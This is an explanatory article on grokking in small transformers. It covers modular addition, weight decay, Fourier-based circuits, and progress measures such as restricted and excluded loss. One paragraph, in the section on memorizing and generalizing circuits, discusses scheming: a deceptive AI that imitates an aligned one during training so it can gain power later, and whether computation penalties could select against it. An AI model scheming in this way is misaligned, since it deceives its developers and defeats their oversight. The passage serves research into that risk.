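# Grokking and the removal of memorizing circuits under weight decay

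## What grokking is and how weight decay works

In grokking, a neural network begins to perform well on unseen inputs long after it has reached near-perfect performance on its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*, after training small networks at OpenAI to fill in tables of arithmetic. Later researchers traced the delay to two mechanisms in the network, one that stores the training examples and one that computes the rule behind them. The rule-based mechanism forms gradually, and the stored examples then fade away, usually under weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, by a small fraction at each training step. Researchers have explained the fading in several ways, and some have asked whether the same process would remove unwanted reasoning from much larger AI systems.

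In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached perfect only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the unseen half, a measure of error, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. Someone who stopped the run at step 50,000 could reasonably have concluded that the network was just overfitting, which means fitting its training examples and little else.

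Power and colleagues left weight decay out of that run to emphasize how late generalization can begin. They used it in most of their other experiments. On one task, composing permutations of five objects, the network needed less than half as many examples with weight decay as with most of the other changes they tried. When the training set held 25 to 30% of the table of all such compositions, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%.

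### Modular addition and the running example

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 = 7. The full addition table for this clock has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. An experimenter trains the network on a random selection of these entries, called the training set, and keeps the rest as the test set. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 7 comes after 6, so it can learn the clock's structure only from how the symbols combine in the examples. Power and colleagues compared the task to a Sudoku puzzle.

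Most of what researchers know about the inside of a grokking network comes from one experiment of this kind. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They used 30% of the table for training, about 3,830 pairs, and tested on the remaining 8,940 or so. The input is the first number, then the second number, then an equals sign. The network converts each symbol into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads, which move information between positions, then combine the two numbers at the equals sign, and a layer of 512 neurons processes the result.

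The output is a set of 113 logits, one raw score for each possible answer. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / (exp(z(0)) + exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(112)))

The cross-entropy loss on an example is −log p(correct answer). A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers has a loss of log 113, or about 4.7, and the loss falls toward zero as the probability of the correct answer approaches 1. For each weight, the gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving every weight a little in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step.

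Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. They computed each gradient on the whole training set ("full batch"), so one epoch is one step. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 epochs, when it jumped to nearly 100%. This happened in all five of their runs from different random starting weights, although the time of the jump varied.

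Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, measure the delay as the number of steps between training accuracy first reaching 99% and test accuracy doing so. The delay can vary widely between runs that differ only in their random start. Manir and Rupa trained a simple two-layer network, without attention, five times on a fifth of the table for addition modulo 97. Four runs grokked, with delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps. The fifth had not grokked when they stopped it at 400,000 steps.

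Grokking also needs the right amount of data. In the set-up of Nanda and colleagues, it occurred when the training set held 30 to 50% of the table. With 60% or more, the network generalized at once, and with 10 or 20% it had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) first described the experiment in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Nanda later added a warning to that account that people overrate grokking as a key to how language models learn, calling it "a fragile and transitionary state". The jump in test accuracy is not always permanent. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) extended the modular-addition experiment far beyond its usual length, and test accuracy eventually fell back to chance.

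### The weight-decay update

Nanda and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent. At each step it changes a weight w as follows:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

Here λ is the weight-decay setting and u is the gradient after AdamW has processed it. AdamW divides a running average of each weight's recent gradients by their typical size, so a weight whose gradients are all tiny can still change at a moderate rate. The factor (1 − ηλ) applies the decay. In the running example ηλ = 0.001 × 1, so every weight loses 0.1% of its value at every step, whatever it does in the network. If a weight had no effect on the loss, decay would halve it about every 693 steps and leave roughly 1/22,000 of it after 10,000 steps. A weight stays constant only when the gradient update cancels the decay, which happens when u = −λw.

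The parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is a standard measure of the weights' overall size. In the running example, decay alone multiplies this norm by 0.999 at each step. In plain gradient descent, adding a penalty of (λ/2) × (parameter norm)² to the loss causes the same shrinkage, because the gradient of that penalty is λw. Many people therefore use "weight decay" and "L2 regularization" (the penalty) as synonyms.

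Adding an L2 penalty to the loss and shrinking the weights directly have different effects when the optimizer rescales gradients. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced AdamW, showed this. If the penalty is in the loss, the optimizer rescales its gradient along with everything else, and weights with a history of large gradients shrink by less than the others. AdamW applies the decay separately, so every weight shrinks by the same fraction. The paper's formula multiplies the weights by 1 − λ, where λ is the decay coefficient, while PyTorch's *AdamW* uses 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, so values of λ reported in different papers may not be directly comparable.

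A decay of 1 is very strong by ordinary standards. PyTorch's default is 0.01, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical value for large language models. Weaker decay slows grokking down. Nanda and Lieberum found that their network still grokked with a decay of 0.01, but took 60 times as long as with 1. Manir and Rupa report that only a narrow range of values works. Both too little and too much decay prevented grokking, in some cases because strong decay kept the network from memorizing its training set. However, they counted a run as a failure if it did not generalize within a fixed number of steps, so some of their failures with weak decay may only have been slow, as in Nanda and Lieberum's experiment.

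### Why training continues after perfect accuracy

Nanda and colleagues point out that cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so descriptions of grokking in which the network generalizes after reaching zero loss cannot be right. Softmax gives every answer some probability as long as the logits are finite. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, but the loss also depends on how far ahead that logit is.

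The loss can still fall a long way after accuracy reaches 100%. Suppose the right answer's logit exceeds each of the 112 others by the same margin m. The loss is then log(1 + 112 × exp(−m)). Any positive margin gives perfect accuracy, but at m = 5 the right answer has a probability of only 57% and the loss is 0.56. At m = 10 the loss is about 0.005, and at m = 20 it is about 0.00000023. The finished network in the running example had a test loss of 0.00000024, so its margins were about 20. Once a network gets every training example right, the simplest way to lower the loss further is to scale up all the logits, which takes larger weights.

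Larger weights lower the training loss, but weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, so larger weights shrink by more. After memorization, the two effects roughly balance and the training loss levels off. This balance fixes the overall scale of the weights, but the network can still change in ways that produce the same logits with smaller weights, or larger logits with weights of the same size. For example, Nanda and Lieberum point out that a network that treats a + b and b + a as the same has only half as much to memorize. Both the loss and weight decay push the network toward such changes, and neither depends on how the network performs on the test set.

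Google PAIR, a research group at Google, has shown the trade directly on a simpler task in which some of the input digits are distractions. The training loss rises slightly just before the network generalizes, as training trades a little accuracy in the probabilities for smaller weights. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir derived a similar sequence mathematically in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. When weight decay is very weak, training first fits the data almost as if there were no decay, and then, after a time proportional to 1/λ, drifts slowly toward a lower parameter norm. On that scaling, cutting λ from 1 to 0.01 would make the drift 100 times slower, not far from the factor of 60 that Nanda and Lieberum observed. The agreement can only be loose, because the theorem covers an idealized, continuous form of gradient descent as decay approaches zero, and a decay of 1 is far from that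 limit.

### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

During the long plateau, the network changes how it arrives at its answers. Researchers who reverse engineer networks use the term "circuit" for a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. Two broad kinds of circuit can do modular addition. A memorizing circuit gives right answers only on the training examples, much as a lookup table with 3,830 entries would. A generalizing circuit computes the underlying rule, so it is also right on the other 8,940 pairs. In the running example, the generalizing circuit adds numbers as rotations around a circle.

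The memorizing and generalizing circuits can be equally accurate on the training set, and they can operate at the same time, since a network's logits can be the sum of contributions from both. Nanda and colleagues found that the generalizing circuit was largely in place before test accuracy jumped, and that the jump came during a later "cleanup" phase, when the rest of the memorizing circuit disappeared. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a constraint on training that discourages complicated solutions).

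It is less certain why memorization comes first. Nanda and Lieberum speculate that a generalizing circuit has several parts that are of little use without the others, so the gradients toward each part are weak at the start, while memorization needs no such coordination. They say they do not know how the network implements memorization, though Nanda has guessed that it is more like one messy curve that passes close to all the training data than a table of separate entries. "Memorizing circuit" is therefore a looser term than "generalizing circuit". Researchers have read the generalizing circuit's rule-based computation out of the weights in detail, but they identify the memorizing circuit mainly by what it does.

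The competition between these circuits drew the attention of people who study scheming, which means behaving well in training as a strategy for gaining power or protecting one's own goals later. Researchers usually predict that a network will learn whatever gives a low loss. Nanda and Lieberum note that this method fails when two different mechanisms do about equally well, and that a deceptive AI system would be such a case, since it would have an incentive to produce exactly the outputs of a system that shared its developers' goals. Something other than the training loss would then have to determine which one the network learns, and one candidate is the amount of computation each requires. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that a deceptive program has to spend computation on planning its deception, so training that favors programs that use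 less computation may select against it. In modular addition, training with weight decay does remove a mechanism that the network no longer needs. This raises the question of whether training might also remove strategic reasoning that an AI system does not need for its training tasks.

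## How a trained network adds numbers with waves

Adding hours on a clock face means adding angles, and a full turn brings the hand back to its starting point, so no separate step is needed to subtract 12. Nanda and colleagues found that the network in the running example adds numbers modulo 113 in much the same way. They reconstructed the method from the trained weights and called it Fourier multiplication, after Fourier analysis, which describes patterns as sums of waves. The Fourier circuit is the set of weights that carries out this method.

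### The circuit step by step

The circuit starts by placing each number on a circle. Let P be the modulus and let k, the frequency, be a whole number. The angle between one number and the next is

w = 2πk / P

in radians, so a full turn is 2π. The number a sits at the angle wa, and its coordinates on the circle are cos(wa) and sin(wa). At frequency 1 the numbers from 0 to P − 1 go around the circle once, in order. At frequency 2 they go around twice, so neighbouring numbers sit further apart. The network's embedding, the table that converts each symbol into 128 values, contains these sines and cosines for several frequencies at once.

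The circuit then has to find the position of a + b. Two standard identities give its coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Every term on the right multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b. Multiplying two inputs is hard for a network, because most of its operations only scale inputs by fixed weights and add them up. Attention can do it, because each head combines the two numbers in shares that depend on the numbers themselves. In the running example, each head's share for the first number is close to ½ plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, and the second number gets the rest. The head multiplies these shares by the sines and cosines it copies, so its output can contain products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Two of the four heads work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two mainly amplify the embedding, so the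 neurons compute the products at the remaining frequencies.

Each neuron adds up its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. ReLU has a bend at zero, and applying a bent function to a sum produces products. Squaring is the simplest case, since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² contains the product xy. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested how much the exact shape of the bend matters. They trained a two-layer network without attention on addition modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions. With x² or |x|, the network still got every sum right. With x or x³, which lack the symmetrical bend of x², accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing.

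The last step compares a + b with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

Each output of the network stands for one fixed c, so cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store, and this step needs no further multiplication of inputs. When P is prime, as 113 is, the left-hand side equals 1 only if c is the right answer, and is smaller for every other c. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies, with a weight α for each:

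logit(c) ≈ α₁cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + α₂cos(w₂(a + b − c)) + …

### A worked example with seven numbers

Take P = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Their coordinates are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). The identities then give

cos(w(a + b)) ≈ (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

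sin(w(a + b)) ≈ (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 102.9°, exactly where the number 2 sits. The scores for all seven candidates are as follows.

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
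| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores highest at 1, but the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 each score 0.62. The closest competitors are different for each of the other frequencies. All three waves peak together at 2 and largely cancel elsewhere, so their sum is 3 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other answer. Softmax then gives the right answer a probability of 85%. Tripling the scores from frequency 1 alone would also give the right answer a score of 3, but its probability would be only 59%.

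Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 would add nothing, because k and P − k produce the same cosine. A modulus of 7 therefore has three distinct frequencies, and a modulus of 113 has 56.

### Why the network uses several frequencies

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are so close together that the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, only about 0.0015 below the right answer. This margin is the same at every frequency, but the wrong answers that score highest differ. At frequency 14, as Nanda and colleagues point out, they are 8 away from the right answer. Frequency 35 gives those same answers a score of −0.99, so adding the two frequencies' scores rules them out. Answers 16 away still score above 0.96 at both frequencies, and adding frequency 52 lowers their total.

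The network's five key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each had a weight of 1, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59, a margin of 2.41. The finished network's loss corresponds to a margin of about 20. A single frequency would need a weight of about 13,000 to reach that margin, while five equal frequencies would need only about 8 each. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it strongly favors using more than one frequency.

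The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a bound for m frequencies chosen at random and weighted equally. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 log P − 2 log(2 − 2ρ)) / (log(π/δ) − 1)

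For P = 113, ρ = ½ and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four random frequencies give a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time. When the team trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks that used a single frequency were rare and appeared only at extreme training settings.

McCracken and colleagues compare the method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set.

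### Evidence from the running example

A network could give the right answers without using this method, so Nanda and colleagues checked each step against the trained weights. They applied a Fourier transform to the embedding to measure how much of each frequency it contained. Only six of the 56 frequencies had any real strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of only the five key ones.

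The neurons showed the same pattern. For 433 of the 512, waves of a single key frequency and products of two such waves explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity over all input pairs. The map from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The neurons' combined activity along each direction was approximately a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93 to 98% of the variance.

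The logits provide a stricter test. The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 input pairs, more than 1.4 million in total. A sum of five cosine waves, with only five fitted weights, explained 95% of their variance. Replacing the logits with this sum lowered the test loss from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005.

A close fit shows that the waves are present, but the network might not depend on them. Nanda and colleagues tested this with ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. This was a small improvement in absolute terms, because the loss was already tiny and accuracy was already perfect, but it means that nothing else in the logits was helping.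 The team later applied the same two kinds of removal throughout training to obtain measures they call restricted and excluded loss.

Another ablation removed the ten key directions from the neurons' activity and left the rest. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 that results from giving every answer equal probability. This result is limited as evidence because the map from neurons to logits contains little besides those ten directions, so removing them cuts off nearly everything the neurons contribute. Removing single frequencies gives better evidence because it separates the frequencies that matter from those that don't.

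### Other networks and other operations

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four used the Fourier circuit, but with different key frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one and 40, 44 and 53 in another. The circuit also appeared with moduli of 53 and 109, in two-layer transformers, and in networks trained on 40 to 90% of the table. Networks trained on 60% or more generalize without delay, so the circuit is not a by-product of grokking.

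The description fits some of these networks better than others. One network, trained on 80% of the table, had two key frequencies, and their cosines explained only 64% of the variance in its logits. The fit was also looser in some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, instead of weight decay. These networks used between five and nine key frequencies, and their embeddings also contained many others. Nanda and colleagues speculate that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation. If so, the small number of key frequencies in the running example is partly a result of using weight decay.

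#### Permutations and other groups

Numbers form a group under modular addition. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Rotations of a clock hand form a group, and so do the ways of reordering five objects. Combining these reorderings was one of the tasks on which Power and colleagues first observed grokking. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the Fourier circuit to any finite group. The network represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and compares the product with each candidate c using the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For clock rotations, the matrices are 2 × 2 and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the method reduces to the Fourier circuit.

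For reorderings of five objects, the network used two sets of matrices in place of key frequencies. One set encodes only whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps, and the other consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained 85% of the variance in the logits. Removing the product of the 4 × 4 matrices from the neurons raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. Chughtai and colleagues found matching results in seven groups and two network designs, although the choice and number of matrix sets varied between random starts. They concluded that networks share a general method but differ in its details, so researchers cannot predict exactly what one trained network will contain from fully understanding another.

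Others dispute this account of reorderings. McCracken and colleagues cite work by Stander and colleagues, who reverse engineered networks trained in the same way and found circuits that sort the reorderings into subsets called cosets instead of multiplying matrices. The evidence from Chughtai and colleagues is also weaker inside the network than at its output. The matrix product accounted for only about 11% of the variance in the relevant neurons, and most of the rest came from the two inputs separately. Different circuits can produce similar logits, so a close match at the output does not establish how the network computes its answers.

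#### Subtraction, multiplication and polynomials

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, studied other operations modulo 97. Networks trained on subtraction had embeddings much like those for addition, with a few strong frequencies, but their later layers treated the two inputs differently. Networks trained on multiplication used all the frequencies about equally, possibly because multiplication modulo a prime becomes modular addition when the nonzero numbers are reordered. A single wave in the new order looks like a mixture of every frequency in the original order.

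Some polynomials produced combinations of these patterns. For example, the network trained on ab + b showed features of both addition and multiplication. Furuta and colleagues found no clear pattern in networks trained on harder polynomials that cannot be factored into simpler expressions, and these networks often failed to generalize. The Fourier circuit therefore describes well how small networks handle addition and closely related operations, but not everything they learn to do in modular arithmetic.

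Similar structures appear in more complicated settings. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a near-perfect match to the theoretical wave pattern in a neuron of a network that solves a compositional arithmetic task that includes modular addition. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) lists several studies that found related features in large language models doing arithmetic. But according to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours, so language models do not necessarily build a separate circle for each modulus.

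### The clock and the pizza

Small changes to a network's design can change how it combines the two numbers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59, comparing ordinary attention with constant attention, which always weights the two numbers equally. They call the Fourier circuit's method the "clock". The networks with constant attention used another method, the "pizza", which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.

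The midpoint works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can identify the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint, much like finding the right slice of a pizza. The logits of the two methods differ by one factor:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

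The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is close to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. In the constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from each circle, and the clock formula about 75%. A single circle gave only 33% accuracy, so this network relied on combining several circles to correct the errors of each, as well as to widen its margins.

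The same network contained traces of circles it no longer relied on. Each of its three main circles had a partner on which the troublesome pairs were no longer opposite each other. The network reached 99.7% accuracy with only the three main circles and 16.7% with only their partners. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the partners formed early to correct the main circles' errors, and that weight decay later pruned them. The partners were still visible in the embedding. The running example has a similar remnant, a sixth frequency that is strong in the embedding but has little effect later on. If the conjecture is right, weight decay can remove a mechanism's influence on the output without erasing all its weights.

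Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, question whether the clock and the pizza are really different. They examined the inputs to neurons in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds of network, the inputs for a given frequency formed a flat disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of their variance. They conclude that the pure clock does not arise in practice.

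This dispute is mainly about where the multiplication takes place. In a pure clock, attention combines the two angles before they reach the neurons, whereas in a pizza the neurons combine them. The running example seems to fall in between, since two of its attention heads supply products for two of the five key frequencies. Zhong and colleagues compared two networks and found that the correct answer's logit depended strongly on a − b in the pizza network and much less in the other. Both sides agree that the output contains waves in a + b − c, the fact that matters most for following the circuit during training.

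### How the features form

In 2026 several groups tried to explain why gradient descent arrives at waves, since training does not necessarily find every circuit that works. He and colleagues gave the most complete account, for their two-layer network with 512 neurons and addition modulo 23. They mostly trained it on the full addition table, which left no unseen examples to generalize to, so they could study how the waves form separately from grokking.

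After training, each neuron's input weights followed a single cosine wave, and its output weights followed another of the same frequency. A wave also has a phase, which describes how far it is shifted along the number line, and the output phase was always twice the input phase. Different neurons had different frequencies and phases, and together they covered all 11 frequencies. If the neurons square their inputs, which simplifies the mathematics, a neuron with input phase φ adds to the logit for c an amount proportional to

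cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the useful one, and it is the same for every neuron with that frequency. The other two depend on φ, so they cancel when summed over many neurons with evenly spread phases. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which individual errors cancel.

The factor in front, which resembles the one in the pizza formula, does not cancel. When the network uses all its frequencies equally, this factor creates small false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, would score 2.5, the false peaks at 3 and 1 would score 0.75 each, and the other answers would score −1. The right answer's lead grows as the weights grow.

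#### Competition between frequencies

Before training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. Let α be the size of one frequency's wave in the input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D the gap between the output phase and twice the input phase. While the weights are small, He and colleagues showed that

rate of change of α ≈ 2Pαβ cos D

rate of change of β ≈ Pα² cos D

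At the same time, D moves toward zero. A frequency therefore grows faster when it is already large and when its phases are already well matched. Different frequencies in the same neuron do not affect each other at this stage, but the one with the best start grows faster than the others until it dominates. The authors call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights largely determine which frequency wins. This helps explain why networks with different starting weights have different key frequencies.

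It does not by itself explain why their network kept all 11 frequencies while the running example kept only five of 56. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies depends on the network's design. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every frequency, but adding either a trainable embedding or more layers sharply reduces the number.

#### Deriving the waves from the data

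The theory of He and colleagues describes how waves compete, but it assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived the waves from the training data. For any fixed a, the addition table gives each b an answer shifted by a, and the early gradients depend on these shifts. Fourier waves are the patterns that keep their form under every shift, so each frequency grows independently of the others. For XOR, an operation on binary digits, the same reasoning predicts patterns of plus and minus ones known as Hadamard functions, and these did appear in the trained network.

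In this theory, weight decay acts as a threshold. A neuron shrinks toward zero unless it develops a strong frequency quickly enough to outgrow the decay. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with 2,000 neurons and addition modulo 113, most neurons shrank, and the few that grew had a clear dominant frequency. They also gave 10% of the training examples random wrong answers, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. Without weight decay, the network memorized everything and failed on the test set. With weak decay, it learned the rule and still remembered the wrong answers. With decay five times stronger, it kept the rule and forgot the wrong answers. When they doubled that decay, training failed. The strength of the decay can therefore determine whether a network that has learned the rule also keeps memorized exceptions.

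These derivations apply mainly to the start of training, while the weights are small, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that they hold throughout. Related theory also covers other groups. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses training on group operations without specifying the features in advance, and *Sequential Group Composition* shows that networks learn such features one after another, starting with the most important.

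He and colleagues also studied grokking in their network by holding back a quarter of the table and adding weight decay. During memorization, every frequency in a neuron grew, but at different speeds, which produced a distorted version of the Fourier solution that fitted the training examples. On the test set, it was right only about pairs whose reverse, b + a instead of a + b, was in the training set. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron while the dominant one continued to grow, and test loss fell sharply. On this account, memorization and the general rule share the same neurons, and weight decay removes the unwanted part of each neuron's weights. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, whole neurons also shrank away, so the memorizing circuit may not have the same form in every network.

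## Progress measures and what "cleanup" refers to

For most of a grokking run, accuracy gives little indication of what is changing inside the network. Researchers therefore use progress measures, quantities that change smoothly during training and reveal a change before test performance does. Barak and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 and based their measure on a theoretical argument. Nanda and colleagues based theirs on the Fourier circuit. They took the key frequencies of the finished network and measured how much the network relied on them earlier in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes working backward from the finished network in this way as typical.

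### The four measures

Restricted loss measures how well the network would do if it used only its key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues write the logits as a sum of waves in a and b. They keep the constant term and the 20 terms that belong to the five key frequencies (four products of sines and cosines for each) and set the rest to zero. A low restricted loss means that the logits already contain a working Fourier circuit, even if other contributions still outweigh it. But the measure can overstate the circuit's progress, because the memorizing circuit also raises the right answer's logit on training examples, and some of that memorization may pass through the filter. Varma, Shah and colleagues identified this problem in a similar filter of their own in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023).

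Excluded loss does the reverse, removing only the key frequencies from the logits and measuring the loss on the training examples. Nanda and colleagues reasoned that memorization should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should leave it mostly intact. A low excluded loss then means the network can still get its training examples right without the Fourier circuit.

Excluded loss treats everything outside the key frequencies as memorization, so it would misclassify a frequency that the network used for a while and later dropped. The measure is also hard to interpret once it exceeds 4.7, the loss from giving every answer equal probability. In the four other networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with the same settings, removing the key frequencies at the end of training gave losses between 6.5 and 11. The remaining logits therefore favored wrong answers, and the exact size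 of such a loss is a poor measure of how much memorization is left.

Both measures can change while the training loss stays constant, as in this made-up example. Suppose that on each training pair, the Fourier circuit raises the right answer's logit by f and the memorizing circuit raises it by m. On each test pair, the memorizing circuit instead raises one wrong answer's logit by m, as Varma and colleagues also assume in a simulation. If f + m is always 12, the losses are as follows.

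| f | m | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 4.7 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.0007 | 0.04 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.0007 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0007 | 4.7 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

In the second row, the Fourier circuit would get every test pair right on its own, but the memorizing circuit's wrong answer still has the highest logit. Test accuracy stays at zero until f exceeds m. Nanda and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the running example. Restricting the network to its key frequencies improved its accuracy during training, which means the network had learned to generalize before it removed the noise that was lowering its accuracy.

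The Gini coefficient here measures how unequal the frequencies are in strength. Nanda and colleagues computed it for the embedding and for the map from neurons to logits. It is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong. When k out of n frequencies are equally strong and the rest are absent, it is 1 − k/n, so five frequencies out of 56 give 0.91. A rising value means the weights are concentrating on fewer frequencies.

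A network can generalize even when its embedding has a low Gini coefficient. Three networks trained with a dropout rate of one half exceeded 99.95% test accuracy, but their embeddings had Gini coefficients of 0.20 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for similar networks trained with weight decay. A high value can also be misleading, because an embedding can contain a strong frequency that later parts of the network hardly use, as in the running example.

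The sum of squared weights, which is the square of the parameter norm, is the total that weight decay acts on. It does not separate the weights of one circuit from those of another. In one run that Varma and colleagues examined, the parameter norm fell between epochs 200 and 1,500 while both circuits' logits for the right answer rose. They suggest that training was removing weights that neither circuit needed. A falling norm therefore does not by itself show that the memorizing circuit is shrinking.

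### Three phases in the running example

Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three phases, followed by a stable period up to epoch 40,000. The first phase, memorization, lasts until about epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while test loss and restricted loss stay high and the Gini coefficients remain fairly flat. The network gets its training examples right without the frequencies it will later depend on. All five of their runs finished memorizing around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times in each.

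Circuit formation lasts from about epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Training and test loss stay flat while the network replaces one way of answering the training examples with another. Restricted loss begins to fall and excluded loss rises. The sum of squared weights declines smoothly, and the coefficients of the five cosine waves in the logits grow smoothly.

Cleanup lasts from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Test loss suddenly drops, the sum of squared weights falls sharply, and the Gini coefficients rise sharply. Restricted loss continues to fall, and excluded loss levels off.

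The network starts removing the memorizing circuit during circuit formation, thousands of epochs before the phase called cleanup. The phase names suggest that it builds the Fourier circuit first and removes the memorizing circuit afterward, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarizes grokking in that order. But excluded loss rises during circuit formation. Excluded loss depends only on the logits that remain after the key frequencies are removed, so growth in the Fourier circuit alone would leave it unchanged. The remaining logits must have become worse at predicting the training examples, which means the network was already relying less on memorization.

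Weight decay alone could nevertheless have removed the memorizing circuit much faster. If the training-loss gradient had stopped maintaining the circuit at epoch 1,400, decay of 0.1% per epoch would have cut its weights to about 1/3,000 of their size by epoch 9,400. Enough of the circuit remained at that point to ruin test performance, so the gradient must still have been maintaining part of it.

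### Evidence that weight decay causes the removal

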